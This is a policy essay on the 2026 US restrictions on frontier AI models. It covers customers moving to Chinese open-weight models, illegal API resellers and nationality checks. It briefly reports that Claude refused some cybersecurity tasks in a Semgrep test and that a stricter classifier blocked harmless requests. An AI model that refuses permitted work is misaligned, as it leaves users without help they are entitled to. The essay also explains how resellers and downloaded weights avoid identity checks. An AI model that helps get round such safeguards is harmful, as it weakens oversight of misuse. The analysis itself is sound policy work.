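Many people predicted that restrictions on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, Bochinski (2026) argued in July that the limits constrained only American customers, since a Chinese model without them was "a download away". Bochinski, a software developer, was using Kimi K3 alongside Claude and couldn't tell their work apart. Bochinski also cited a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 beat Claude at cybersecurity tasks, and attributed the result to Claude refusing some of the tasks.

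For one developer who liked Kimi, price mattered at least as much as the restrictions. Kimi K3 cost $3 for each million tokens (pieces of words) a user sent and $15 for each million it produced, compared with $10 and $50 for Anthropic's best model. The basic Claude subscription no longer included Fable, a change Bochinski blamed on Fable's cost.

Demand for open models rose in July. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it presented K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. But by then Fable 5 had been back for more than two weeks. K3's weights weren't yet available either, so the new subscribers were paying for Moonshot's hosted service.

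The June ban is a poor test of whether restrictions make users switch. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after only three days on sale, so few customers can have come to depend on it. They could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were easier substitutes than a model from a new supplier. GLM-5.2 also came out in June, and after 7 July many subscribers had to pay extra for Fable. The ban, the release of GLM-5.2 or the extra charge could each have caused a rise in the use of open models that summer.

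Usage figures could help show whether the ban or price led users to switch to open-weight models. If it was the ban, use of those models should have jumped in the days after 12 June, mainly among customers who had been using Fable or Mythos. If it was price, the increase should have started when cheaper models appeared or Fable's terms changed. The best records would come from services that offer many companies' models, because they show the same customer switching between models.

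A temporary ban could still have a lasting effect on the customers who do switch. A European bank that has bought hardware for an open-weight model and trained its staff to use it has little reason to switch back when the ban ends, especially if it thinks the US government might impose another. The bank's security would depend on how well it maintained the model. In the 1990s, foreigners who wanted strong encryption usually had to add a separate product to their ordinary software. An open-weight model is more convenient than such an add-on because it can do the same general work as the model it replaces.

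### Resold access and checks on nationality

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were taking programs designed for authorised security tests, which let AI agents carry out an attack, and combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers give people unauthorised access to a company's hosted models, usually through an account in someone else's name.

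Downloaded weights and resold access both avoid identity checks. Nobody needs an account to run downloaded weights. With resold access, the provider checks the account holder but doesn't learn who is writing the requests, so even a perfect nationality check would confirm only that the reseller was American. A criminal in Spain could therefore buy access from a reseller even though a hospital in the same city that obeyed the rules would lose it.

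But the checks are still useful. People who buy resold access are using a hosted model, so classifiers still apply and the provider can close accounts with suspicious activity. Vetted accounts are harder to share discreetly because the provider knows what work to expect from them. OpenAI also requires individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key, which makes reselling more awkward, though a reseller could log in and pass on other people's requests.

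The NCSC's findings are also only weak evidence that restrictions on the strongest models have failed. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that their tools let them work faster, more persistently and at a lower cost but gave them no new abilities. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. It did not publish how many attackers used open models and how many bought access. Those figures would help show whether stricter identity checks could make much difference.

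Nationality is a particularly poor basis for a check because it is a weak guide to what someone intends to do. The June order, for example, would have excluded a Canadian defending a Canadian power grid, but not an American criminal. A provider can judge risk much better if it knows a customer's employer, systems and past behaviour.

### Rules that stay after their reason has gone

The June ban and the screening of GPT-5.6 customers ended after talks with the government, not on a date set in advance. Officials can lift a licence requirement like the June order quickly, but they can also leave it in place if they lose interest in it.

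The Biden administration's export category for model weights stayed in US regulations for almost two years, although the government never enforced it. The chip rule that removed it is an "interim final rule", which normally takes effect before the issuing department has considered public comments. Although it is called "interim", such a rule usually stays in force until the department replaces or withdraws it.

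The 1996 scheme for 56-bit encryption is a better example, because companies had to renew their permission every six months. A six-month limit would suit an AI restriction too, since open-weight models tend to catch up in about that time. Officials who wanted to renew the restriction would have to show that it still kept capabilities from attackers.

But rules for hosted models can't control weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The US government has so far left open weights alone, and Mozilla wrote in September that the government had debated a ban and decided against it.

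The ban under the June order lasted less than three weeks, but some of its results have already outlasted it. Anthropic kept its stricter classifier, though it planned to refine it to block fewer harmless requests. It also set no end date for its commitments to the government, which include taking part in a clearinghouse for software flaws. Many of these commitments probably improve security.

Identity checks can outlast the models they were built for. OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Red on 7 August under names ending in "latest", according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, so developers don't have to request a new tier for each model. When OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, users had to set up Daybreak before they could send a request.

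Nationality checks could last in the same way. A company that fears another order like the one in June has good reason to build a system that verifies users' nationality in real time. Once the system exists, it costs little to keep, and officials may find it easier to impose the next restriction. The banks' special certificates similarly outlasted the export rules.

The records used to verify defenders could become a security problem too. A provider may need to know defenders' names, their employers and the systems they protect. If it keeps that information after the restriction ends, anyone who steals it would learn who guards which power grid or bank.
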